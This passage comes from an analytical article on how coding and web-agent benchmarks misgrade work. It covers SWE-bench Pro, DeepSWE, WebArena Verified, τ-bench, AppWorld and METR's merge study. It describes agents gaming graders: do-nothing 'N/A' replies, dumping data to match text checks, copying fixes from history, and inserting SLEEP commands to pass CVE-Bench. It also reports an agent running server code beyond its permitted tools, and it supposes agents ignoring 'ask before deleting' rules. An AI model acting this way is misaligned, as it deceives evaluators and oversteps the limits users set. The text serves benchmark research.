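OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and did not name a replacement. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges later flagged 258 of the public tasks (35%) as overspecified. The judges looked only for tests that reject valid work, so the figure excludes tasks with weak tests. Aggarwal and Hu also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version whose developers collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. If OpenAI's estimate is right, about 100 broken tasks were not among the 119.

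### What Datacurve's percentages mean

Two months before OpenAI's audit, the startup Datacurve published its own check of SWE-bench Pro. It picked 30 public tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each three times, for about 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests "accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

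The 8.5% and 24% must be shares of all the attempts that Datacurve reviewed, although this wording suggests that they are the false positive rate a (the share of wrong patches that passed) and the false negative rate b (the share of correct patches that failed). VentureBeat also reports that 32% of all verdicts were wrong, which is close to the sum of the two figures, 32.5%. If they were a and b, the overall share would be their average, weighted by the numbers of wrong and correct patches, so it couldn't be higher than 24%.

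If the published percentages are shares of all attempts, the false positive and false negative rates are higher than those percentages. Suppose the tests passed half of the attempts. Subtracting the 8.5% that passed wrongly and adding the 24% that failed wrongly gives a true success rate of 65.5%. The tests would then have rejected 37% of the correct patches (24 of every 65.5) and accepted 25% of the wrong ones (8.5 of every 34.5). Whatever share of the attempts passed, the score for this sample would be 15.5 percentage points too low.

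The figures warrant caution because the judge was a language model and no person reviewed its verdicts. The 900 attempts also came from only 30 tasks, and a single unfair test can cause up to 30 wrong rejections, so a different selection of tasks could give quite different results. Datacurve published the audit to promote its own benchmark, DeepSWE, but it released the data and the agents' attempts so that others could check them.

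Some of the evidence is easy to verify, however. In one task, the developer had reorganised the code around a private helper function. An agent wrote the same logic inline, and its patch failed because the tests imported the helper. This is the same problem as in the pylint example, and this benchmark was designed to prevent it.

Each task in DeepSWE has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does, not how the code is organised. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 113 original tasks in 91 repositories and five programming languages. The reference solutions add 668 lines on average, though the instructions are less than half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro.

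*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) describes a program that searches tests for names, file paths and text that the task never states. In benchmarks whose task descriptions came from release notes or model-written summaries, at least a third of the tasks had tests containing such unstated details. Almost none did in benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

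Datacurve reported that DeepSWE's graders wrongly accepted 0.3% of attempts and wrongly rejected 1.1%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with a study by Yao and colleagues, in which generated tests overturned passing verdicts on about 20% of all attempts. Both groups used language models to look for wrong patches in the same benchmark, though not necessarily in the same attempts. Either Datacurve's judge missed many wrong patches or the generated tests rejected many correct ones, and only a careful reading of the disputed patches could settle which. It may well be that DeepSWE's tests seldom reject correct patches but still accept too many wrong ones.

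In June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the projects' history. The Decoder reports that the change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, which put it above Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

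If models could not pass broken tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Pro would be about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, passing 587 of the 731 public tasks. The engineers' review left 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The AI agents' review flagged fewer tasks as broken, and by that count the model must have passed at least 56 of them.

Some of these passes are unsurprising, because a test that is too weak accepts incomplete patches as well as correct ones. A task with such a test is broken as a measurement but not difficult to pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in about 69 tasks, and the agents in about 30. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 other broken tasks by the engineers' count, or at least 26 by the agents'.

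An overly strict test rejects only the correct patches that differ from the gold patch in a particular detail, and an agent may happen to choose the same detail as the developer. Aggarwal and Hu found examples of this among the four supposedly sound tasks that their judges flagged. The tests required choices that the task text left open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message, yet nearly all the leading agents passed. On Verified, the 30 leading submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

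A passing test doesn't show how an agent arrived at the expected choice. The agent may have followed the project's conventions, which is a useful skill, but it may also have found the original fix in the project's history or remembered it from its training data. GPT-5.2, for example, apparently remembered a new Django parameter that its task didn't explicitly require.

Ding measured how much these hidden details matter on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software development. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or path that the agent could not infer from the description. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the agents' ranking but changed their scores on individual projects, because the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original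 developers' names.

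## When a web end-state check gives the wrong verdict

WebArena's checks make the same two mistakes as SWE-bench's tests. They accept some attempts that don't do what the user asked, and they reject many that do. Wrong rejections seem to be more common, so a WebArena score is more likely to be too low than too high.

### How often people disagree with the rules

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had a team of six experts judge 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks. The experts looked at the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and decided whether the agent had achieved the goal. The table compares their success rates on WebArena with those from WebArena's own rules and from GPT-4o, which judged whole attempts:

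| Model | Experts | WebArena's rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules scored every model too low, by 24 points for Claude but only four for Qwen. Because the errors were uneven, the rules ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher.

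The published figures correspond to 310 attempts, of which the experts judged 119 successful and the rules accepted 81. Lù and colleagues report that 79.0% of the accepted attempts were real successes, which works out to 64. The rules therefore accepted 17 of the 191 failed attempts, a false positive rate of 9%, and rejected 55 of the 119 successful ones, a false negative rate of 46%.

These rates may not hold for WebArena as a whole. Lù and colleagues drew up to eight tasks from each combination of website and type of check, so rare types of check are overrepresented. The experts can also be wrong. A second expert who judged GPT-4o's WebArena attempts agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Disagreement at that rate could explain some of the 72 wrong verdicts, but probably not most. Using the same data, which covers all five benchmarks, Xue and colleagues reported an average gap of 9.8 points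 between rule-based and human success rates.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found a smaller gap with a newer model. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups and reviewed every failed attempt. They changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. This added 9 to 14 successes per set-up, raising the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

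The wrong verdicts also distorted a comparison between set-ups. Raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 lowered the official count of successful tasks from 49 to 43, but after the review the counts were 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues didn't review the attempts that the rules had accepted, so their corrected scores still include any false positives.

Zhu and colleagues seem to contradict these findings, since they report that WebArena overestimates agents' performance by 5.2%. They attribute this to string matching in their introduction, but in their detailed findings they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and also attribute it to the model that judges some answers. Daniel Kang, a co-author, gives 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points in a blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Neither the post nor the paper's discussion of WebArena names the agent or explains how the researchers counted the errors,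 so it is unclear whether the figure would hold for other agents.

There is no contradiction if the 5.2% counts only wrong acceptances. In Lù and colleagues' sample, the 17 wrongly accepted attempts are 5.5% of all attempts, close to that figure. The 55 wrong rejections outnumber them, so the check understates the overall success rate.

### Wrong verdicts on answers

The `must_include` check passes any answer that contains the reference text. In the task whose references are "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", an agent that couldn't find the customer could pass by pasting in the shop's whole customer list. The answer "The customer is not Sean Miller, and his address is not sean@gmail.com" would also pass.

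Zhu and colleagues warn about both weaknesses and measured the first on τ-bench, the benchmark with simulated airline and shop customers. Some of its tasks require the agent's reply to contain a certain text, which can be as short as "4". An agent that output all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. An agent could also pass most of those tasks by doing nothing. The exceptions made up 2% of all airline tasks and 3.6% of all retail tasks.

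The stricter check, `exact_match`, can reject a correct answer because of the words around it. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and failed because the answer had to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

That verdict is fair only if the task told the agent to give the name alone. Zhu and colleagues count ignoring a user-specified format as a real failure, which is reasonable when another program has to read the answer. But a person who asked the question in ordinary English would be satisfied with the sentence.

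The third check, `fuzzy_match`, leaves the comparison to a language model, which can make mistakes. In Kang's example, the agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive eight, but didn't give the total, which is 53. The model accepted this answer. To notice the error, it would have had to add the two numbers itself.

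Zhou and colleagues had tested GPT-4 on comparing answers and reported nearly perfect performance. Zhu and colleagues credit WebArena for this test in their checklist, but in their summary of findings they write that WebArena uses a model judge without validating it. The Boston task didn't need a model judge. If it had asked for a single number of minutes, a program could have compared 53 with 63.

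Having a model judge the whole attempt instead of the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges, and for each one, at least 30% of the attempts it accepted were failures. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted the attempt. Across the five benchmarks, GPT-4o recognised 83% of the real successes, compared with 56% for the official rules, but it also accepted many more failures than the rules did, so it overrated all four models on WebArena.

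### Wrong verdicts on pages

For a navigation task, the grader may check the URL of the page where the agent finishes. In the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", the agent has to end on one exact GitLab URL, whose only query parameter is the user's name. If the agent also sorts the list by date, the URL gains a second parameter, and the grader's `exact_match` check rejects it even though the page still shows the user's merge requests.

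Checks that read text from a page can fail because of a change that no user would notice. To read a new forum post, WebArena's locator looks for a page element labelled `submission__inner`. If an update to the forum software renamed that element, the locator would find nothing and every post would fail the check. WebArena avoids this by keeping its websites frozen, which also makes them hard to update.

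Some tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, use live websites, and changes to those sites have caused its grader to mark correct work as wrong. In one case, the grader looked for an element labelled `search-date` that the site had removed. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. They report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the loss could be that large only if the agent completed all 13 broken tasks, so the figure is safer to read as an upper limit.

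### Ambiguous tasks and wrong references

A grader can also apply its rule correctly and still give the wrong verdict when a task has more than one reasonable answer. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. One question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of "the country with the smallest population". If several countries are tied, a correct query could return all of them or only one, and a grader that compares the results with a single reference will reject one of these answers. WebArena's task about the customer with the most cancellations would have the same problem if two customers were tied.

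References can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that almost 12% of the reference queries in a sample of about 500 BIRD tasks were incorrect. WebArena's use of two annotators per question should catch careless mistakes, but not an error that both made, such as overlooking a second page of orders.

Vague tasks can make scores too high as well as too low, because a lenient evaluator may accept any reading of the task. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examined WebVoyager, the live-website benchmark on which several agents had reported scores close to 90%, and found ambiguous wording and inconsistent ways of running the tasks. With clearer tasks and procedures, OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6%, compared with a published 87%. Changes to the websites between the two evaluations may explain some of the difference.

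### An agent that does nothing

An agent that ignores every website and always answers "N/A" will pass all of WebArena's impossible tasks. Their share of the benchmark follows from the scores of Zhou and colleagues' best GPT-4 agent, which were 13.02% on achievable tasks, 44.44% on unachievable ones and 14.41% overall. If u is the share of tasks that are unachievable, then

13.02(1 − u) + 44.44u = 14.41,

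u = (14.41 − 13.02)/(44.44 − 13.02) ≈ 4.4%.

This is 36 of the 812 tasks. Zhu and colleagues give the same figure, 4.4%, for an agent that does nothing. They found that the judge accepted an empty reply as well as "N/A".

In 2023, a score of 4.4% was almost competitive with Google's text-bison-001, which scored 5.05%, and GPT-3.5, which scored 5.10% in its weakest set-up. Those 4.4 points matter less now that leading agents score around 70%, but they can still affect close comparisons because agents differ in how readily they give up.

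The original results show that an "N/A" answer can be weak evidence that a task is impossible. When its prompt included the instruction about impossible tasks, GPT-4 correctly called 28 tasks impossible and wrongly called about 426 others impossible. Only about 6% of these claims were right, but the 28 correct ones made up almost 30% of its successes.

τ-bench is much more vulnerable, although it checks the state of the environment more thoroughly. It compares the whole final database with a reference, and for some tasks it also checks the agent's reply for required text. But the agent that returned empty responses passed 6% of the retail tasks as well as 38% of the airline tasks, because these are requests that an agent should refuse.

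Repeating the test doesn't expose an agent that does nothing. τ-bench can also report the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k tries. A real agent's score on this measure usually falls as k rises, because it makes different mistakes each time. The do-nothing agent always behaves the same way, so it scores 38% for any k.

On both benchmarks, the right outcome for these tasks is an unchanged website or database. WebArena also requires the agent to say that the task is impossible, but it accepts a stock answer that the agent can give without investigating. In the τ-bench tasks with no required text, the grader checks only the database. An unchanged database shows that the agent didn't make a forbidden change, but not whether it looked up the ticket, understood that it was non-refundable and refused, or never replied at all.

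A grader for such tasks needs some evidence besides the final state. It could require the agent to give the specific reason for refusing. Alternatively, the benchmark could pair each task with a nearly identical one in which the ticket is refundable, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always does nothing would then fail every pair. Zhu and colleagues also recommend that benchmarks publish the score of a trivial agent.

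### What WebArena Verified changes

*WebArena Verified*, which the software company ServiceNow released in December 2025, tries to fix most of these problems. Its developers manually reviewed all 812 tasks, along with their reference answers and checks. They kept the original websites but clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the grading rules. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* page describes the overall design, and the main differences are:

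| | WebArena | WebArena Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Identical text, contained text or a model's judgment | Exact comparison after converting values to a standard form |
| Impossible tasks | "N/A" | A specific error code |
| Navigation and changes to a site | Address or content fetched by a locator | Recorded requests to the website |
| Kind of task | No separate check | The agent has to state whether it retrieved, changed or navigated to something |

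The agent has to return its answer in a fixed structure with separate fields for the kind of task, the status and the data. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* illustrates this with a task to find the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns a list of months and counts, and may write "Jan" for one month and "March" for another. The grader converts all the months to full lowercase names and the counts to numbers, then compares the list with the reference. It can also convert dates, prices, addresses and coordinates to a standard format before comparing them.

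This blocks the tricks that work on `must_include`. An agent that lists every customer returns too many items, and an agent has nowhere to write that the customer is not Sean Miller. It also prevents wrong rejections like the one for Acadia National Park, if the agent puts only the name in the data field.

Requiring the agent to state what kind of task it performed prevents another false positive. In some retrieval tasks, the original grader checked only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent that misunderstood the task and opened the page without reporting the data would pass. The new grader rejects this agent because it gave the task type as navigation instead of retrieval.

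The developers also removed the model judge, which meant rewriting tasks that had no single correct answer. In one example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the original task asked for the main criticisms of a product and the relevant sentences from its reviews. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check the new answer reliably, but the task is different and easier. The agent no longer has to read the reviews and decide which complaints matter, and a criticism in a four-star review doesn't count.

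According to ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*, the old rule for impossible tasks gave an agent credit for answering "N/A" even after minimal exploration. The agent now has to choose among five error codes, which cover missing information, forbidden actions, lack of permission, invalid data and unknown errors. ServiceNow estimates that a guess is right about one time in five, so random guessing would earn credit for about seven of the 36 impossible tasks, or 0.9% of the benchmark.

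If most of the impossible tasks involve missing information, an agent can pass most of them by always giving that as the reason. The codes for reporting why a task is impossible can also cause new wrong rejections. When a user without administrator rights asks to delete a project, an agent could reasonably report either a lack of permission or a forbidden action, but the grader accepts only one.

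*WebArena Verified* reports in its abstract that the changes reduced false negatives by about 11% on the baseline agent. This could mean either that the number of wrong rejections fell by 11% or that the false negative rate fell by 11 percentage points. If that agent's false negative rate had been 46%, as in Lù and colleagues' sample, it would have fallen to 41% on the first reading and 35% on the second. The abstract gives no figure for false positives.

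The developers now also average the success rates of the 241 templates, so a template with many variants doesn't count for more than one with few. They report 95% confidence intervals with the results.

WebArena Verified Hard, a smaller version of the benchmark, has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract but 258 in the current *WebArena Verified* release. The abstract gives an 83% reduction in evaluation cost, which matches the smaller set, since 137 is 17% of the full benchmark's 812 tasks. If cost is proportional to the number of tasks, the released set saves only about 68%. Scores on "Hard" are comparable only if they come from the same task list.

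### Whether a recorded request proves a change

When someone opens a page or submits a form, the browser sends a request to the website's server, which replies with a status code such as 200 for success. WebArena Verified records these messages while the agent works. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, the grader can compare a request's address, settings and submitted data, and the server's status code, with the expected values. A task counts as done only if every check passes.

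The check doesn't depend on the page's layout, and anyone with the recording can regrade an old attempt without running the website. The grader can also ignore settings that don't matter, such as a session number, which helps it recognize equivalent addresses.

The abstract says the benchmark will "verify backend state for state-changing tasks", meaning the data stored on the server. But ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* describes checks on requests, and a request is only evidence that the agent tried to change something. Many websites return status 200 even when they reject a form, and show an error message on the page. ServiceNow acknowledges that its recordings can't show whether specific text appears on a page, so the grader could miss that message.

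The agent could also make the right change and then undo it. Depending on the task's settings, the grader either checks only the last relevant request or accepts any request that matches. If any match is enough, an agent that posts a comment and then deletes it will pass, and so will one that submits the same order twice. Querying the database at the end of the attempt would reveal both mistakes, if the query counted the orders.

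Checking requests can also wrongly reject a result, because the same change can often be made in more than one way. GitLab, for example, lets users edit a file through different editors, which may send different requests. ServiceNow's example of a navigation check requires the agent to reach a product page from the search page. Like Mind2Web, though to a lesser degree, this check grades the path, so an agent that found the product through a menu would fail even though it ended up on the right page.

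CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, but its original grader could pass agents that hadn't done so. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader checked for this attack by looking for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database's log. But the command could appear there without running, so agents could pass by adding it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this check overestimated performance by 32.5%.

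Inferring the result from a request is more reliable in WebArena Verified, because its websites start from a known state. If the developers have confirmed that a certain request creates a certain post, the same request should normally create it again. The inference is weaker if the agent has already changed something that affects the result, or changes the result afterwards. A saved copy of the final database would cover those cases and could still be graded later, though it would take more storage than a list of requests.

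### What a sound state check needs

Zhu and colleagues set out three requirements for checking a final state. The reference should include every state that a successful agent could reach. The check should cover parts of the environment that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change. And the required state should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by doing something trivial. They rated three benchmarks as follows:

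| Requirement | WebArena | τ-bench | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all valid final states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks what should stay the same | No | Yes | No |
| Trivial changes are unlikely to pass | Yes | No | Yes |

The first rating for WebArena seems generous, given that a harmless extra parameter in a URL can make a correct page fail. τ-bench's check can accept every correct result because each task has only one correct final database. Comparing the result with a single correct answer wouldn't work for a forum post, which an agent can word in countless ways.

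For such tasks, a grader can treat the two parts of the state differently. Let s₀ be the state before the attempt and s₁ the state after it. Let R be the part that the task is about, such as the new post, and V(s₀) the set of all valid results for that part. A sound check would then be

done ⟺ R(s₁) ∈ V(s₀) and everything outside R is the same in s₁ as in s₀.

An agent asked to write a post can do so in any acceptable way but must leave the rest of the site unchanged. In practice, the check has to ignore harmless changes, such as an updated last-login time. An agent that does nothing passes whenever the starting state is already a valid result.

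V depends on s₀ because the same instruction can require different results from different starting points. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task in the project-tracking program Linear. The agent must assign an item called Plot B3 to Rashida and keep its current status. That status was "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in a second version. A grading program written by a DeepSeek model stored "Active" as the required value. On the second version, it rejected an agent's correct work and accepted an attempt that had wrongly changed the status to "Active". Another program by the same model read the status before the attempt and got every verdict right.

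Ning and colleagues had two DeepSeek models write 96 such programs each, then changed the starting data in a way that altered the correct result. After the change, 82 of one model's programs and 79 of the other's judged every test case correctly.

Other evidence suggests that models have more trouble writing end-state checks than checks for tool-calling tasks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote grading programs for existing agent benchmarks. On average, their programs accepted 79.2% of valid results in tasks that involve calling tools, but only 27.7% in tasks graded on the final state. Missing and unusable programs count against the models, so overly strict rules are not the only cause of the lower figure. Even the best model on the state tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.6.

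Checking everything outside R is also difficult when a website stores thousands of records. AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, tests the changes in its database. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) audits 48 AppWorld tasks for unwanted changes that those tests might miss.

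## What both criteria leave out: quality, side effects and rules

A coding agent can write a fix that works but that no developer would want to maintain. A web agent can do what the user asked but also change something else. Either kind of agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. SWE-bench and WebArena often count such attempts as successes.

### What each check could observe

A program could read all of a patch or all of a website's final state, because both are finite. But reading a patch isn't enough to tell whether it is correct, because correctness depends on what the code does with every possible input, and tests can try only a few.

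Most web tasks have a simpler goal, such as creating, changing or deleting a record. The database has a fixed number of records when the agent stops, so a grader could compare each one with its value before the attempt. If WebArena fails to detect that an agent edited an old comment, it is because nobody wrote a check for it.

If this argument is right, some gaps in SWE-bench's tests are unavoidable, while most gaps in a web check come from its designers' choices. This conclusion is inferred from how the two rules work, not from experiments, and it holds only if the evaluator can read everything the agent affected.

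Emails and payments often break that condition. A shop's database may record that the shop sent an email, but not whether it arrived. A card payment also appears in the bank's records, which an evaluator can't read or reset. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that the same action on a website can have different consequences depending on delayed updates and changes made by other services. A grader that reads the database as soon as the agent stops would miss a payment that the shop collects overnight.

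Designers can get around this by simulating the outside services too. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) gives agents business tasks that can involve a simulated inbox, calendar, customer database and messaging platform, and grades only the data in them at the end. A sent email is then a record the grader can check. The grade still doesn't show how a real customer or bank would have responded.

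Reading is harder to detect from the end state than writing, because an agent that opens a confidential file may leave the same data behind as one that never opened it. To enforce a rule against opening the file, the grader needs a log of what the agent did.

Where the evaluator does control the data, checking it is safer than trusting the website's messages. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran agents on ordinary websites and on versions altered to cause difficulties. In one type of alteration, the site reports success but the server changes nothing. Six agents made 504 attempts under this condition, and 70% of the attempts failed. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false confirmation and stopped without checking the order. A grader that relied on the server's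 reply would have marked this attempt as a success.

### Three cases under both rules

A patch can pass SWE-bench's tests and still make the code harder to maintain. Suppose a program rejects dates written with slashes, and the agent fixes this by copying a 200-line function, changing one line of the copy, and using the copy only for those dates. The tests pass, but anyone who later fixes a bug in the original function will have to find and fix the copy too.

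Web tasks can have the same problem. If an agent is asked to take 10% off all shirts in a shop, it might create 40 separate discounts, one for each shirt currently listed, instead of one discount for the whole category. A check of current prices would pass, but the next shirt the shop adds would sell at full price. A category discount is in effect a small program that also applies to future products, so current prices show only a sample of what it does. The difference between tests and state checks therefore depends on the task as well as the benchmark.

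Both criteria can miss changes that the task didn't ask for. If an agent carries out WebArena's task "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke" but also deletes an honest customer's review, a check that covers only Yoke's reviews will still pass. Similarly, a patch might fix the issue but remove an unrelated function. SWE-bench rejects that patch only if one of the listed tests depends on the function.

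An agent can reach the right result while breaking a rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete some reviews and adds, "Ask me before you delete anything." If the agent deletes exactly the right reviews without asking, the database ends up the same as if it had asked. Similarly, a coding agent might open a folder of customer records that it was told to leave alone, use them to reproduce a bug, and write a correct patch.

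| Case | SWE-bench's tests | Check of the requested change | Comparison of the whole database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works but is hard to maintain | Pass | Pass | Depends on whether the reference specifies the single discount |
| Makes one extra change | Pass, unless a listed test covers it | Pass | Fail |
| Breaks a rule on the way | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An agent may also complete a task in a way that nobody thought to forbid. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an agent that could use only a fixed set of tools on ServiceNow's business software. On 12 tasks, it wrote and ran code on the server to get data that none of the tools gave access to. A grader that checks only the agent's answer can't distinguish this from an ordinary lookup.

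### Extra changes in practice

The second case has close parallels in existing benchmarks. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* repeated the last one, so that one coworker received two. AppWorld's tests still passed, because they match each new request to a person but don't count the requests.

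The audit repeated the final action in 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates. The tests accepted a harmful duplicate in all three tasks from two templates, the payment template and one in which the agent adds songs to a queue. They rejected the duplicate in three other templates. In the remaining 11, repeating the action caused no additional counted change. With one added line per template to check the number of new records, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct solutions.

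By contrast, AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 attempts in which the auditor had left out part of the work or entered a wrong value. These figures can't show how often the tests are wrong in general, because the auditor chose the edits after reading the tests' code.

Agents sometimes send duplicates unprompted. Of 249 earlier AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the same call, and six of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, so none was wrongly counted as a success.

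WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow's software, does try to detect extra changes to forms. A script in the page sets a warning flag if the agent edits a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the grader ran only after submission, it passed all 36 attempts that had filled in an extra field. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem in a later test. A user who read WorkArena's code has also reported that its check for deletion tasks would accept an agent that deletes unrelated records, as with Yoke's reviews.

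Yin and colleagues give the grader for every task a list of changes the agent must make and a list of data it must not touch. For the task "mark all five unread invoice emails as read", the grader requires five changes and forbids changes to any other message.

On the altered websites, their six text-reading agents passed 33% of attempts on average. The published breakdown implies that in another 11% or so, the agent made every required change but also modified protected data. A grader without the second list would have reported a success rate of about 43%. Some alterations added decoy records and other traps, so agents may make fewer unwanted changes on ordinary websites.

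A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that fails after damaging a customer's records. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in older desktop software, grew partly out of discussions with people in healthcare and administration who worried about this difference. It sorts attempts into four outcomes instead of two.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

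In its main study of merge decisions, from March 2026, METR asked whether maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. About 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The rest had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests had wrongly rejected any. Five AI models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

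The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR made the task somewhat easier for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to require new tests.

Because reviewers can disagree even about a good patch, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. On average, they still rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small problems.

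METR treats 68% as the score that perfect work would get and divides each agent's merge rate by it. An agent whose patches would be merged for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR published the average gap between test scores and merge rates with and without this adjustment, and the two gaps imply the other figures in the table:

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
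| Issues with a patch that passes the tests | About 58% | About 58% |
| Issues with a patch that maintainers would merge | About 23% | About 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

After the adjustment, then, maintainers would merge a little over half of the patches that passed.

METR's margin of error for the gap, about five points either way, leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. That uncertainty alone would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. Test scores would be well above merge rates at either end of that range.

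The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest gap may partly reflect how strict that person was.

The maintainers could reject a patch for not properly fixing the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as code that was too long or unlike the rest of the project. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 did clearly worse than Anthropic's models.

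METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model had a 50% chance of success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and eight minutes when it meant maintainer approval. The exact lengths are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified contains few very short or very long tasks. METR found weaker evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores. That difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

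### Whether "resolved" should mean "mergeable"

When a maintainer rejects a patch for not fixing the issue, that contradicts SWE-bench's verdict of "resolved". So does a rejection for breaking other code, which the pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch. But working code rejected for its style still resolves the issue. The 24-point gap includes all three kinds of rejection, so it overstates how often "resolved" is wrong.

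METR's adjusted figures imply that maintainers would reject about 42% of passing patches, compared with the earlier estimates that 8% to 20% are incorrect. The studies covered different agents and used different standards, but the difference suggests that a large share of METR's rejections concerned quality.

The comparison with human work is also uneven. OpenAI notes that pull requests often develop through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The human patch in SWE-bench is the result of that process, while the agent's patch is a first draft. METR makes the same point. It doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

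METR lists several other limits. It tested one benchmark with one agent program, and newer models may do better. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic tests and style checks that projects normally apply to new code. The issues were old, and some reviewers may have recognised the human patches.

Maintainers also accept patches that don't work as claimed, so merging is an imperfect standard for this reason too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine had no significant benefit or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked.

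*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a program that looks for poor or risky code to examine 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents, and concluded that merging is not a reliable sign of quality. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests, including many that introduced new warnings from the code checker Pylint. Because these pull requests reorganised existing code, their acceptance rate isn't comparable with the rate for the fixes in METR's study.

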